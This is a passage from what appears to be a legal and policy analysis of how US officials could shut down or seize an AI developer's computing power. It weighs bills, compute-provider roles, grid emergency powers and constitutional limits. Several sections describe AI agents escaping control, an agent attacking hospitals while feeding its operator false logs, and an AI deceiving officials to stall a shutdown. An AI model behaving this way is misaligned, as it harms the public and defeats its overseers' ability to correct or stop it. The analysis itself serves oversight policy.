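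Congress may override some of these state rules. According to Broadband Breakfast, the FRONTIER Act, from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would bar states from placing new obligations on AI developers over risk transparency, audits and incident reports. Trahan published a revised outline on 19 November that would keep state laws that protect the public better than the federal one. Lieu also wants federal law to set a minimum standard. The original version of the act could weaken the states' reporting rules without giving federal officials any power to stop a model.

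### Where recklessness matters

The Sanders–Casar bill's criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones, so an executive could go to prison without having intended to build a system with a forbidden trait. Schlangen counts this among the bill's problems, and the vagueness of the traits makes it worse because executives could hardly know which risks to avoid.

As introduced in February, the Illinois General Assembly's bill for an *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026) would protect a developer from liability for critical harms caused by its model if the developer had published a safety protocol and a transparency report. The developer would lose this protection if it had caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. Victims could then sue for damages in the usual way, but the state would gain no control over the developer's compute.

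The European Commission can fine a provider that broke the rules intentionally or negligently, but it can ask for a model's withdrawal without proving intent or negligence. Like the Kill Switch Act, the European law bases intervention on danger and treats fault as a ground for punishment.

### Which laws would let officials take the machines

| Law or proposal | Who is covered | Trigger | Strongest measure | Can officials seize hardware? |
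|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act (bill) | $100 million of compute and $500 million of revenue | A covered incident outside testing | Shut down the system | No |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (bill) | Anyone, with a pause above 10²⁵ operations | A banned ability, or breaking the pause | Dissolve the company, imprison individuals and destroy the system | The sponsors' summary includes no such power |
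| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (bill) | Models above 10²⁶ operations | Release without complying with the testing programme | Bar release and fine at least $1 million a day | No, but officials would study nationalisation |
| Center for AI Policy's model bill (draft) | Advanced AI, in tiers | An emergency involving a major security risk | Halt development and take control of sites | Yes |
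| Amodei's plan (proposal) | Frontier developers | A training run that officials judge too risky | Block the run | No |
| SB 27, California (bill) | $1 billion of research spending and a model above 10²⁵ operations | Exceeding the cap or breaking the waiting period | Court orders and daily fines | No |
| EU AI Act (law) | General-purpose models, with extra duties above 10²⁵ operations | Breaking the rules or a serious systemic risk | Withdraw or recall the model in Europe | No |
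| SB 53, California (law) | 10²⁶ operations, with extra duties above $500 million of revenue | Breaking the disclosure or reporting rules | Fine up to $1 million per violation | No |
| RAISE Act, New York (law from January 2027) | Similar to SB 53 | Breaking the disclosure or reporting rules | Fine up to $3 million per repeat violation | No |

The only clear power to confiscate an AI developer's computing equipment appears in a bill that never became law. In April 2024 the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group in Washington, published the Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act as a model for Congress. It would have created a federal agency to issue permits for the most advanced systems. In an emergency, officials could have suspended those permits, ordered a developer to stop work, and taken possession of AI equipment and the places that housed it.

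Those powers would suit a model that its developer could not or would not switch off, because officials who held the building could cut the power without the developer's cooperation. They would also have required a great deal of trust in the agency, whose head could have used emergency powers for a limited time before the president had to decide whether to continue them.

Even this bill based action on how dangerous a developer's systems were. A careful developer could have lost control of its data centre because its model turned out to be more dangerous than anyone expected, while a reckless one would have kept its machines if its systems posed no major security risk.

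## Carrying out an order when others own the machines

If a reckless developer's managers obey an order, they can have their staff switch off a model within minutes. If they refuse, or have lost control of the model, officials need help from companies that may have done nothing wrong, such as the compute provider that owns the chips or the utility that supplies the electricity.

*Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a Brown University white paper by Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026), arranges the responses to an out-of-control AI as a ladder from monitoring to cutting the power. The higher steps are less precise and cost more. The table is based on this ladder, with the chip supplier added.

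| Who acts | What they can do | Why it might not be enough |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Stop the model and cancel its agents' passwords | Copies may run on machines the developer does not control |
| Compute provider | Suspend the developer's account | The developer may have other providers |
| Data-centre operator | Shut down machines in the building | The operator may refuse until a court orders it to act |
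| Internet companies | Disconnect the site | Officials must reach every company with a line into it |
| Chip supplier | Refuse to sell more chips | Chips already delivered keep working |
| Electricity utility | Disconnect the site from the grid | The site may have its own power |

Sometimes the developer can't carry out a shutdown order. Colgan and colleagues imagine a mid-sized firm that licenses a developer's model, retrains it for commercial hacking work and runs it as an agent on rented machines. The agent breaks into hospitals and utilities and extracts payments, while giving the firm false logs. Ordering the developer to switch the agent off would achieve nothing, because the developer controls neither the retrained agent nor the hardware.

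### What a compute provider can do

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes that compute providers help enforce AI rules, much as airlines keep passenger records, check identities and refuse to board some people. It gives providers four roles. As securers, they protect machines and model weights from attack and theft. As record keepers, they log how much compute each customer uses, which helps investigators identify who was responsible for an incident. As verifiers, they check who their customers are and what they are doing. As enforcers, they restrict or cut off customers who break the rules.

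If a court banned a developer from training but let it keep serving users, the provider could help check that it obeyed. Heim and colleagues think providers could probably use their billing records and basic technical data to distinguish large-scale training from serving users, and to measure how much compute each used. The provider would need to see the developer's code and data to tell what the developer had trained on or whether it had run a required safety test.

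A provider can suspend an account in minutes if its contract allows, but a court can't act until someone brings a case. Hugging Face cut off OpenAI's agents two days after they took control of its servers, and California sued four months later. Once asked, a federal judge can issue a temporary restraining order the same day, sometimes without hearing the other side, but the order normally lasts no more than 14 days.

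Providers may hesitate because they would lose rent and the developer might sue for breach of contract. A court order largely removes the worry about a lawsuit, and it can bind a provider that is not a defendant. Under the federal rules, an injunction also covers anyone who knows about it and acts "in active concert" with the defendant. In Arista Records v. Tkach (2015), a New York judge applied this rule to Cloudflare, whose internet services helped people reach a pirate music site. Cloudflare lost despite arguing that the site would stay online without it. A provider that knowingly kept a forbidden training run going could expect similar treatment.

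Federal judges can also order outsiders to help. In United States v. New York Telephone (1977), the Supreme Court allowed an order requiring a telephone company to help the FBI record the numbers dialled from two phones. The burden on the company was small, and the FBI had no other practical way to record them. Isolating one customer's machines might meet that test, but closing a whole data centre would be much harder to defend as a small burden.

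None of this works well when the developer and the provider are the same company. Google, for example, would have to enforce an order against its own AI lab. Heim and colleagues want the rules to cover in-house computing too, but an outsider would then have to check the logs.

American providers also have less of a legal duty to monitor their customers than Heim and colleagues anticipated. Their paper used President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI as its case study. Under that order, providers were to report foreign customers who trained highly capable models, and Heim and colleagues wanted to extend record-keeping to domestic customers. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

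### Musk's claim to Colossus 1

A provider may also want to withdraw compute on its own judgment. Elon Musk wrote on X in May 2026 that he was happy to lease the Colossus 1 data centre to Anthropic after meeting its senior staff and being impressed (quoted by Willison). He added that SpaceX could take it back if Anthropic's AI did anything to "harm humanity" (Roytburg, 2026, *Elon Musk called Anthropic ‘evil’ 3 months ago*, Fortune).

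Outsiders cannot check whether the contract gives SpaceX this right. According to *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), when staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates share sales, asked about publishing the agreements, SpaceX replied that they were ordinary business contracts that it did not have to file. The description in SpaceX's May prospectus, which Willison also quotes, covers the price and the 90-day exit but does not mention harm to humanity.

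According to Anthropic's October filing, neither side can give notice to end one of the two agreements until March 2027, so giving notice would not return all of SpaceX's machines until about the end of May. To take them back in an emergency, SpaceX would need a harm clause in the contract or a court order.

If the clause exists, SpaceX would presumably decide first whether Anthropic had harmed humanity, and a judge or arbitrator might review that decision after Anthropic had lost the machines. The phrase is vague enough to cause a long argument. For example, Anthropic's models broke into four real systems during security tests, which harmed some people but would be hard to describe as harming humanity as a whole.

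SpaceX also has conflicting interests. It develops its own AI models, so it could gain from weakening Anthropic. But one customer, which Bloomberg identified as Anthropic, supplied 34.5% of SpaceX's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, according to Cape Fear Advisors. That gives SpaceX a strong reason to overlook misconduct, although it told the regulator that it could easily find other customers for the machines. Musk had called Anthropic evil three months before the deal, and Gene Munster, an investor, told Fortune that the provision mattered less than "who's running the provision", because Musk can change his mind.

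A better contract would list specific events, such as a confirmed break-in at another company, and let an independent expert decide whether one had occurred. The provider could then act quickly without being the only judge of its competitor.

### Cutting the electricity

Colgan and colleagues conclude that neither federal nor state officials could lawfully cut an AI system's power at short notice. If companies will not act voluntarily, the realistic route is through the courts, and disconnecting a site from the grid is at best a weak fallback. Even a lawful order might fail, for example because the site has backup power or because it is hard to find where the model is running.

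Some obstacles are institutional. Officials may not agree in time that anyone has lost control of the system, and a capable AI could prolong their disagreement by deceiving them. The legal powers to make internet companies disconnect a site are unsuitable, untested or both. Colgan and colleagues also complain that current proposals focus on who should decide to stop a system and neglect how to do it. The AI Kill Switch Act has this weakness, since officials would need a court to make a defiant company comply.

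The white paper is about systems that have escaped human control. A developer with reckless leaders may still control its models, which makes an order easier to enforce because a judge can threaten named people with fines or jail. Officials would need the electricity company's help only if those people refused to comply or could no longer stop the model.

The main federal emergency power over electricity is section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act. The energy secretary must first find an emergency caused by a sudden rise in demand, a shortage of electricity or equipment, or "other causes", which might include an AI attack on power stations. The secretary can then require the "generation, delivery, interchange, or transmission" of electricity. But all four actions involve supplying electricity, so officials would have to persuade a court that the section also lets the secretary withhold it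 from one customer.

The government used this power differently in its October 2026 order. PJM, which runs the grid in all or part of 13 states and Washington, D.C., faced unusually warm weather while many power plants and lines were down for maintenance. Energy Secretary Chris Wright granted it emergency powers from 13 to 16 October, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Secretary Secures Mid-Atlantic Grid Ahead of Anticipated Stressed System Conditions* (2026). As a last resort, PJM could move data centres and other large customers onto backup generators, according to its *Operations Update* (2026). The data centres would have kept running, leaving more grid electricity for other customers. To stop an AI model, the government would also have had to forbid the use of the generators.

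A newer part of the Act, section 215A, fits some AI emergencies better. If the president declares a grid security emergency, which can include a malicious electronic attack, the energy secretary can order measures to protect the grid for up to 15 days at a time. The secretary might use this power to disconnect a data centre whose agents were attacking power stations, but it would not help if they were attacking hospitals.

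States mostly regulate the service utilities provide to customers, which further limits what federal officials can do. In October the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission rejected most of a PJM plan to curtail power to large users that had not brought new generation to match their demand. The commission said the plan intruded on the states' jurisdiction and appeared discriminatory (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan*). A federal plan to disconnect one developer because of its leaders' conduct would invite both objections.

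### Other customers, evidence and weights

The Megaupload case shows how acting against a company that rents its machines can harm the machines' owner and the company's customers. In January 2012, American prosecutors charged the file-sharing site with copyright crimes and searched servers it rented from Carpathia Hosting in Virginia. They copied some of the data and left Carpathia with 1,103 servers that it could not safely wipe and reuse. Carpathia said keeping them cost $9,000 a day. Kyle Goodwin, who filmed high-school sports in Ohio, lost access to videos he had stored on the site, and his lawyers were still trying to recover them five years later.

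The same delay would cost an AI compute provider far more. At an assumed rent of $2 per chip per hour, 100,000 idle chips would lose:

100,000 × 24 × $2 = $4.8 million a day

A provider could eventually recover its property through the innocent-owner defence, but one with loans to repay might go out of business first. If several customers share a site, an order can name the developer's account instead of the building to avoid disrupting the other customers.

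Hospitals and businesses that use the model would also lose a service. The July version of the energy orders exempted backup generators at hospitals, emergency call centres, water works and similar sites, according to the Department of Energy's *PJM Interconnection, L.L.C. Order No. 202-26-33A Regarding Backup Generation Resources* (2026). A court could similarly let a developer keep serving a list of essential customers. If the newest model was too dangerous even for them, the developer could offer an older one, though a hospital might need time to check that its software still worked properly with it.

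A sudden shutdown can also destroy evidence, because a computer loses the contents of its working memory when the power goes off. If the danger allows a short delay, the provider should first copy the drives and save its records of who used the machines. Most of the evidence of what executives knew is in emails, meeting notes and incident reports. These are on ordinary office systems, which an order limited to the data centre would not cover.

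The model's weights are harder to deal with. If the court orders them destroyed, investigators can no longer run the model to test what went wrong. If the developer keeps them, it can start the model again. Government custody would prevent that, but would give officials a powerful model that they might want to use and thieves might want to steal. A court could instead have a neutral custodian hold an encrypted copy, and split the key between the court and the developer so that neither could decrypt the copy alone. The developer and its providers would then have to delete or lock every other copy.

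### Renting somewhere else

A developer that loses one provider can turn to others. Anthropic plans to build its infrastructure with six partners, according to KSL's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout*, so an order to one of them would not affect the other five.

An expelled developer would still find it difficult to replace a large training cluster quickly, because of the same computing shortage that lets SpaceX find new customers easily. Cape Fear Advisors notes that SpaceX could end its agreements with Anthropic before the replacement capacity arrives. Anthropic has another $213.8 billion of computing arrangements that are conditional or can be terminated, but it expects to spend only $4.3 billion of that by the end of September 2027, while the SpaceX agreements cost $9.3 billion a quarter at full delivery.

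Running an existing model is much easier to move, since one copy needs perhaps a few dozen chips, so an order that named only the old data centre would fail. An effective order would have to forbid the activity on any machines, whether that is training above a certain size or running a particular model. It would also have to cover the developer's subsidiaries and bar the developer from selling or licensing the weights to a friendly company that could carry on. The court could require the developer to list all its compute contracts, and officials could compare the list with providers' records.

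Providers would need to know about the order and check who was behind each large account, because a developer could rent through a broker or a new company. Notifying the five largest owners would cover most of the world's AI compute. Smaller providers would matter more if the aim were to stop someone from running a single copy of a model.

Orders are also harder to enforce when the data centres are abroad. An American judge can forbid a San Francisco company to use machines in another country and punish its executives if they disobey, but usually cannot make a foreign provider switch the machines off. Heim and colleagues therefore think oversight through compute providers depends on many countries adopting it, so that developers do not move to wherever the rules are weakest.

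## Constitutional limits on taking a developer's computing power

Even when a statute authorizes officials to confiscate a developer's computing power, they must obey the US Constitution. They have to give owners a fair hearing, pay for property they take for public use, and keep punishments in proportion to the offence. They also can't use confiscation to punish a company for its opinions. Officials can still take a reckless developer's computing power within these limits, but the limits make some ways of doing it much slower and more expensive than others.

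### When the hearing has to happen

The Fifth Amendment bars the federal government from depriving anyone, including a company, of property without due process of law. The Fourteenth Amendment applies the same rule to the states. An owner is entitled to notice of the case against it and a fair chance to answer, normally before it loses anything. In some situations the government can take the property first and hold the hearing afterwards.

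Judges often decide whether it can by using the test from Mathews v. Eldridge (1976), which the Social Security Administration's *SSR 76-23c* (1976) reprints. The government had stopped George Eldridge's disability benefits on the strength of his medical file, without first holding a hearing with witnesses. The Supreme Court told judges to weigh:

- the private interest at stake
- the risk that the existing procedure will produce a mistake, and how far another safeguard would reduce it
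- the government's interest, including the cost of the extra procedure.

Eldridge lost, even though people in his position waited more than a year for a final decision. He would get the missed payments back if he eventually won, doctors' reports were fairly reliable evidence on the main question, and hearings for everyone who asked would have been expensive. The court contrasted his case with welfare payments, which recipients need to survive and for which eligibility often depends on whether a witness is telling the truth.

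Suppose AI agents on 100,000 rented chips are attacking hospitals, and federal officials seize the machines without warning. The private interest is large, because at $4.8 million a day in lost rent, a five-day wait for a hearing would cost the provider $24 million and a one-year wait about $1.75 billion. Winning later would help these companies less than it would have helped Eldridge, because no court can give a developer back the time it lost to its rivals.

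The risk of a mistake depends on what officials have to decide. Network records can usually show whether a machine is attacking a hospital, much as medical reports showed whether Eldridge could work. It is much harder to judge from a file whether a chief executive consciously disregarded a danger, because that depends on private conversations and on which witnesses to believe. A law that required proof of recklessness before an emergency seizure would therefore require a full hearing when there was little time to hold one.

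The government's very strong interest in stopping the attack does not justify keeping the machines after the agents have stopped, or seizing them at all if the provider could isolate them within minutes of a phone call. A court would probably let officials halt the machines at once, with a hearing to follow within days. It would require a full hearing before anyone permanently lost the chips.

### Mines, houses and cars

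The Supreme Court has approved immediate orders to stop dangerous work. In Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining (1981), it rejected mining companies' challenge to a law that required inspectors to halt a mine immediately if a violation put the public in imminent danger. Congress had passed the law partly because of the Buffalo Creek flood of 1972, when a coal-waste dam collapsed and killed 124 people. The operator could ask for temporary relief from the order and get an answer within five days, and the order lapsed after 30 days unless officials held a public hearing near the mine.

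The U.S. Supreme Court upheld these orders, reasoning that protecting public health and safety is one of the oldest grounds for acting before a hearing. A trial judge had found five days too long for the government to answer and cut the deadline to 24 hours. The justices reversed that change because the companies had not shown that the five-day limit had harmed them or was generally unreasonable. The AI Kill Switch Act could leave a developer waiting up to a week for an answer while an order stayed in force, but it would probably survive a similar challenge.

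A shutdown order also takes less from the owner than a seizure. In *Concerned Citizens of Appalachia, Inc. v. Andrus* (1980), a federal district judge in the Eastern District of Tennessee considering the same mining law stressed that the government only told the operator to stop and never took physical control of a mine.

Land and buildings get stronger protection under *United States v. James Daniel Good Real Property* (1993). Police had found 89 pounds of marijuana at Good's home in Hawaii. More than four years later, federal officials seized the house with a magistrate's approval, without notifying Good beforehand. The U.S. Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that he should have had notice and a hearing first, because a house can't be moved or hidden. To seize a building before a hearing, the government must show that a milder measure, such as a restraining order or a bond, would not prevent its sale,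 destruction or continued illegal use.

The majority was also suspicious because the government profited from forfeitures. It quoted a 1990 memo in which the attorney general urged prosecutors to increase forfeitures to meet a $470 million budget target. Officials who wanted a developer's chips for the government's own AI projects could expect similar suspicion.

Movable property is easier to seize, as the U.S. Supreme Court's *Culley v. Marshall* (2024) confirmed. Halima Culley had lent her car to her son, and Alabama police took it after finding marijuana inside. She recovered it 20 months later by showing she was an innocent owner. The court held 6–3 that police may seize a car before a hearing if someone could otherwise remove, destroy or conceal it. The state must then hold a timely forfeiture hearing, but it need not hold an earlier hearing on who keeps the car in the meantime.

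Judges assess timeliness by looking at how long the delay was, what caused it, whether the owner asked for a faster hearing, and how much it harmed the owner. Culley contributed to her own delay by taking six months to answer the state's complaint and another year to raise the defence that won. A compute provider would surely move faster, but it would also have more to lose. If chips have a useful life of five years, a 20-month delay would use up a third of it, worth about $830 million on a cluster that cost $2.5 billion.

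A data centre has features of both the house and the car. The building cannot be moved. The chips are legally movable property, but nobody could unplug and hide 100,000 of them overnight. The model's weights, however, can quickly be copied elsewhere or erased. A trillion weights stored at one byte each would take 13 minutes to transfer over a connection of 10 gigabits per second. The best argument for acting without warning is therefore that the weights could disappear, but a judge could address that risk by secretly ordering the provider to block copying and preserve the drives.

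In Culley, Justice Neil Gorsuch, joined by Clarence Thomas, wrote that the Mathews balancing test is for government benefits and does not control cases about private property. They would usually require the government to win a trial before taking property, unless history supports an exception, as it does for pirate ships and smuggled goods. If their view prevailed, the government would need a historical parallel to seize a data centre before trial. One candidate is North American Cold Storage v. Chicago (1908), in which the Supreme Court let health officials seize and destroy rotten poultry before any hearing.

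### When the government has to pay

The Fifth Amendment also requires "just compensation" when the government takes private property for public use. Under the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in Horne v. Department of Agriculture, this rule covers personal property, such as chips, as well as land. To support raisin prices, the government had required growers to hand over part of their crop, which in one season was 47%. Marvin and Laura Horne refused, and officials fined them nearly $700,000. A federal appeals court sided with the government, partly because it thought personal property deserved less protection than land, but the Supreme Court disagreed.

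In 2015, the Supreme Court rejected the distinction between personal property and real estate for physical takings. The case concerned a government program that took raisins from growers. Harvard Law School's *Takings clause applies to physical seizure of personal property* (2015) explains that this was a physical taking, even though growers received any profit left over when the government sold the raisins. The Institute for Justice's *U.S. Supreme Court Rules in Favor of Property Rights* (2015) quotes a passage saying the government has a "categorical duty" to pay for a car just as it does for a home. If the Pentagon took over a provider's chips for a year, it would owe a fair rent.

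Congress could not easily avoid paying for chips by requiring companies to hand them over in exchange for a licence. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2015) notes that the government argued the Hornes had chosen to enter the raisin market, and the court replied that selling produce is not a special government benefit. A law that let companies sell AI services only if they gave the government a tenth of their chips would have the same problem.

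The government usually doesn't have to pay when it only restricts how an owner uses its property. In Hodel, the court found that merely enacting the mining law was not a taking, since owners could still mine under conditions or use their land for something else. In Tahoe-Sierra Preservation Council v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency (2002), it held that even a 32-month freeze on building was not automatically a taking. The government would therefore probably owe nothing for a ban on training that left the chips available for other customers, or for a cap on research like the one in California's SB 27.

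The government can sometimes destroy property without paying for it. Cedar rust is a fungus that does little harm to red cedars but ruins nearby apple trees. In the 1920s, Virginia's state entomologist ordered landowners to cut down many ornamental cedars. A court allowed them $100 for the cost of felling and let them keep the wood, but they got nothing for the loss of the living trees. In Miller v. Schoene (1928), the Supreme Court unanimously upheld the order. The state had to either destroy the cedars or let the fungus ruin the apple trees, and it could choose to save the more valuable apples.

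The government can also forfeit property without compensating the owner, even when the owner is innocent. Tina Bennis's husband used the couple's car to have sex with a prostitute, and a Michigan judge ordered the car forfeited as a public nuisance. In Bennis v. Michigan (1996), the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that the state owed her nothing for her half. Michigan had acquired the car lawfully through forfeiture, not through its power to take property for public use, so it did not have to pay her.

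The government pays for requisitioned property, but not for forfeited or destroyed property, because a requisition puts a public expense on somebody who did nothing to cause it. If the army needs chips, taxpayers should buy them rather than make one company supply them for free. Forfeiture responds to a crime committed with the property, and destruction ends a harm that the property is causing to other people. That reasoning is convincing for a guilty owner, but much less so for Bennis, or for a provider whose customer let its agents escape. Section 983 now gives innocent owners a defence against federal forfeiture, but that protection is statutory, so Congress could repeal it.

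Miller v. Schoene fits a model's weights better than the developer's chips. If a model is dangerous, deleting its weights removes the danger and gives the government nothing of value. The chips are harmless once wiped, so officials would find it hard to justify destroying them. If officials used the chips to train the government's own models, a court would probably treat that as a requisition unless the government had first obtained them through a lawful forfeiture.

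The government could also owe compensation if it kept a developer's model weights. In Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto (1984), the Supreme Court recognised trade secrets as property protected by the Takings Clause. A court that ordered payment for a frontier model's weights would have to value something that developers almost never sell outright.

### How large a forfeiture can be

The Eighth Amendment bans excessive fines, and the Supreme Court applies that ban to forfeitures that are at least partly a punishment. The leading case is *United States v. Bajakajian* (1998). Hosep Bajakajian tried to leave the country with $357,144 in cash without reporting it, and prosecutors sought to confiscate all of it. The Congressional Research Service explains that the money was lawfully his and he meant to use it to pay a lawful debt. He could have taken it abroad legally by filling in a form. The court held,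 by five votes to four, that forfeiting the whole sum would be grossly disproportional to the offence.

The court compared the forfeiture with the $5,000 maximum fine under federal sentencing guidelines:

$357,144 ÷ $5,000 ≈ 71

Suppose a developer's agents use a $3 billion cluster to do $50 million of damage, and prosecutors prove a crime and ask for the whole cluster. Federal law generally allows a fine of up to twice the victims' loss, which would be $100 million here.

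| | Bajakajian | AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the property | $357,144 | $3 billion |
| Maximum fine | $5,000 | $100 million |
| Property ÷ maximum fine | 71 | 30 |
| Damage | Minimal | $50 million |
| Property ÷ damage | Too high to be useful | 60 |

The developer's forfeiture looks somewhat more proportionate than Bajakajian's, but the court set no ratio at which a forfeiture becomes unconstitutional. The ratio also depends heavily on which fine the forfeiture is divided by. The statute Bajakajian broke allowed a fine of up to $250,000, which would have given a ratio of only 1.4. The majority preferred the guidelines because they reflected how minor his offence was.

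The ratio also can't show how serious the developer's offence was. An attack that cost $50 million but nearly shut down a region's hospitals is worse than one that cost the same and threatened nobody. Recklessness matters too, since a company that ignored repeated warnings is more to blame than one that forgot to file a form. Courts also disagree about whether to consider the effect on the owner's livelihood, which would matter to a developer with only one cluster.

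In *Jouppi v. State* (2025), prosecutors sought a pilot's plane, worth about $95,000, because he had flown a passenger carrying beer to a village that banned alcohol. The maximum fine was $10,000. The Alaska Supreme Court held that he had not shown the forfeiture to be excessive, taking into account the damage that illegal alcohol does in such villages. Prosecutors could make a similar argument about the wider danger of escaped AI agents, even if a particular escape did limited harm.

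Forfeiting only the machines involved would be easier to defend. If the agents had used 2% of the cluster, those chips would be worth $60 million, close to the damage the agents caused. The Supreme Court has never decided whether the ban on excessive fines protects companies at all. That question matters less in federal civil forfeiture, where Section 983 lets any claimant ask for a reduction.

### How precise the standard must be

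A law that imposes punishment is invalid if ordinary people cannot tell what it forbids, or if it lets officials punish whomever they like. Courts tolerate more vagueness in business regulation because, as the Supreme Court explained in Village of Hoffman Estates v. Flipside (1982), companies can consult the rules in advance and ask regulators to clarify them. The Court added that a vague law is less objectionable if it applies only to people who knew what they were doing.

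An executive who consciously ignored a danger can hardly complain of having had no warning, so a law based on recklessness is less open to that objection. But the law would still need to specify which dangers count. Experts disagree widely about how likely advanced AI is to cause a catastrophe, so a ban on "creating unjustifiable risk" would leave executives guessing which training runs were legal.

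Mining companies in Hodel also objected that the grounds for stopping a mine were too subjective, pointing to three orders against one company that officials had later overturned. The Supreme Court replied that these reversals showed the appeals process was working, though a pattern of abuse might present a different case. It found the law specific enough because it defined imminent danger as a condition that a rational person would not accept while waiting for repairs. It noted that it had upheld looser wording before, including a rule in Fahey v. Mallonee (1947) that let regulators take over a savings association whose management was "unsafe or unfit".

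That phrase might not hold up in court if a regulator copied it for AI developers. The justices in Fahey relied on the long history of bank supervision, which had given such words a settled meaning, and they warned against creating new crimes in "uncharted fields", which AI still is. A law would be easier to defend if Congress named specific conduct, such as repeating a hacking test after a written report that agents had escaped, without first fixing the route they used.

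### Laws aimed at one company

The Constitution forbids bills of attainder, which are laws that punish particular people without a trial. A statute that declared a named developer's leaders reckless and confiscated its data centres would probably count as one.

One case closely resembles that example. In February 2000 a leak shut down a reactor at Indian Point, a nuclear plant near New York City owned by the utility Con Edison. The state legislature found that the company had not taken reasonable care and barred it from charging customers for the cost of the outage. In Consolidated Edison v. Pataki (2002), a federal appeals court struck the law down as a bill of attainder, because the legislature had itself judged the company to be at fault and punished it. Con Edison may well have run the plant badly, but that was not for lawmakers to decide.

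Congress can name a single target if it has a purpose other than punishment. In 1974 it passed a law placing Richard Nixon's presidential papers and tapes in government custody. The Supreme Court upheld the law in Nixon v. Administrator of General Services (1977), because Congress wanted to preserve historical records and Nixon's were the ones at risk. A law ordering the government to hold one dangerous model's weights securely might survive for a similar reason. The government might have to pay for them, though, since an appeals court later ruled that it had taken Nixon's property and owed compensation. His estate settled for $18 million in 2000.

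Congress would be safer writing a general rule and leaving a court or agency to decide who broke it. The rule can cover only a handful of companies, as long as Congress has a reason for limiting it that way other than hostility to one of them.

### Speech and retaliation

Developers can also argue that closing down a model restricts free speech. People express ideas in computer code, and users of a chatbot receive information from it. The law on this is unsettled. In Garcia v. Character Technologies (2025), a case about a teenager's suicide, a federal judge in Florida declined at an early stage to hold that a chatbot's output was speech.

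A developer would have a weak speech claim if officials shut down its model for breaking into other people's computers. In Arcara v. Cloud Books (1986), New York wanted to close an adult bookshop because customers were using it for prostitution. The owners argued that this would interfere with selling books. The Supreme Court allowed the closure because the state was responding to the prostitution, not to the books. The same reasoning would apply to a data centre from which AI agents were attacking hospitals. A government that closed a chatbot because it disliked the model's political answers could not rely on this reasoning and would need an extremely strong justification.

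A developer could also accuse officials of using safety as an excuse to punish it for criticising them. A federal judge in California accepted such a claim from Anthropic in its dispute with the Pentagon, while an appeals court in Washington rejected one. Under Mt. Healthy v. Doyle (1977), a company must show that its speech helped to motivate the action, but the government can still win by proving that it would have done the same thing anyway. A dated record of agent escapes and ignored warnings would help the government prove this. The developer would have a much better case if officials began compiling that record the day after it criticised them in an interview.

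Officials cannot avoid this rule by getting a compute provider to act for them. In NRA v. Vullo (2024), the National Rifle Association alleged that a New York regulator had pressured insurers to drop it because of its views. All nine justices agreed that this, if true, would violate the First Amendment. The same objection would arise if officials threatened a cloud company's government contracts to make it cut off an outspoken customer.

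The Supreme Court held in Wisconsin v. Mitchell (1993) that the First Amendment allows the government to use a person's words as evidence of intent. If a chief executive had warned publicly that a test could let AI agents escape and then approved it without precautions, the warning would help to prove recklessness. But punishing the executive for the warning itself would be unconstitutional.

### Searching a developer's computers

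A government that limits how a developer uses its chips needs a way to check compliance. Lawfare describes the possibility of building mechanisms into the chips that let regulators verify what the chips are doing. Most proposals rely on compute providers to report their customers' activity, which raises questions about privacy and speech.

Lu (2025), in *Compute Monitoring*, argues that the Constitution protects a customer's training data and model weights much more strongly than records of its computing use. Providers already record how many chips a customer uses, for how long, and who pays. Customers have little Fourth Amendment protection for these facts because they have voluntarily shared them with another company for ordinary business purposes. Training data and model weights are more like the contents of a locked container, especially if the customer has encrypted them and kept the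 key. The largest cloud companies also offer "confidential computing", which protects data even while the machines are processing it, so the provider cannot see it.

The Fourth Amendment restricts the government, not private companies, so it matters who decides to search. Lu uses the example of child sexual abuse images. Federal law requires online companies to report such images when they find them, but not to look for them. A federal appeals court therefore held in 2020 that Google was not acting for the government when it scanned its customers' files. If Congress ordered providers to inspect every large training run for signs of danger, the providers would probably become the government's agents, and their searches would have to meet constitutional standards.

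The Supreme Court has applied the rule against illegally obtained evidence to civil forfeiture since 1965, so the government might lose its claim to a developer's computing cluster if it learned about the offence through an unlawful search.

Cloud providers also have constitutional rights. In City of Los Angeles v. Patel (2015), the Supreme Court ruled that hotels must have a chance to object to a neutral decision-maker before police inspect their guest registers. A law that let officials demand a provider's customer records on the spot could be unconstitutional for the same reason. The court has allowed warrantless inspections in a few heavily regulated industries, including mining, but it did not include hotels among them and might not include cloud computing.

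Reporting requirements can also raise a First Amendment issue, because they compel the provider to speak. Courts usually accept this when the information is factual and uncontroversial, such as a training run's size and date. Lu thinks it would be harder to require a provider to report whether a customer's model could be used maliciously, since that is a judgment the provider may be unable to make.

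Lu's boldest argument is that the government would violate free speech if it made providers build a back door into their encryption. The FBI demanded something similar from Apple in 2016 to get into a gunman's iPhone, but found another way in before the courts settled the question. Lu reasons that privacy software expresses a company's values, and that forcing the company to weaken it makes the company contradict its public promises. Her argument goes too far if it lets any business turn a marketing promise into a constitutional right. Courts have often distinguished code that communicates ideas from code that performs a task. Her practical objection is stronger, since a back door into every customer's data is a very broad way to look for a few dangerous models.

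These problems are much smaller when officials are investigating one developer. They can get a warrant based on specific evidence, and a judge can order the developer to unlock its files. Companies lack the privilege against self-incrimination that would let an individual refuse. For routine monitoring, Lu recommends limiting reports to objective measures of use, but she acknowledges that the easiest things to measure may not best reveal danger. For example, a regulator could know that a customer used 50,000 chips for a month without knowing whether the resulting model can attack a hospital.

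### State rights to compute

Some states have tried to give computing power extra protection. In April 2025 Montana enacted a Right to Compute Act, which covers hardware, software and most other tools for processing information. Any state government restriction on owning or using these tools for lawful purposes must be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored" to a compelling government interest. Courts use much the same test, known as strict scrutiny, when a government censors speech because of its content.

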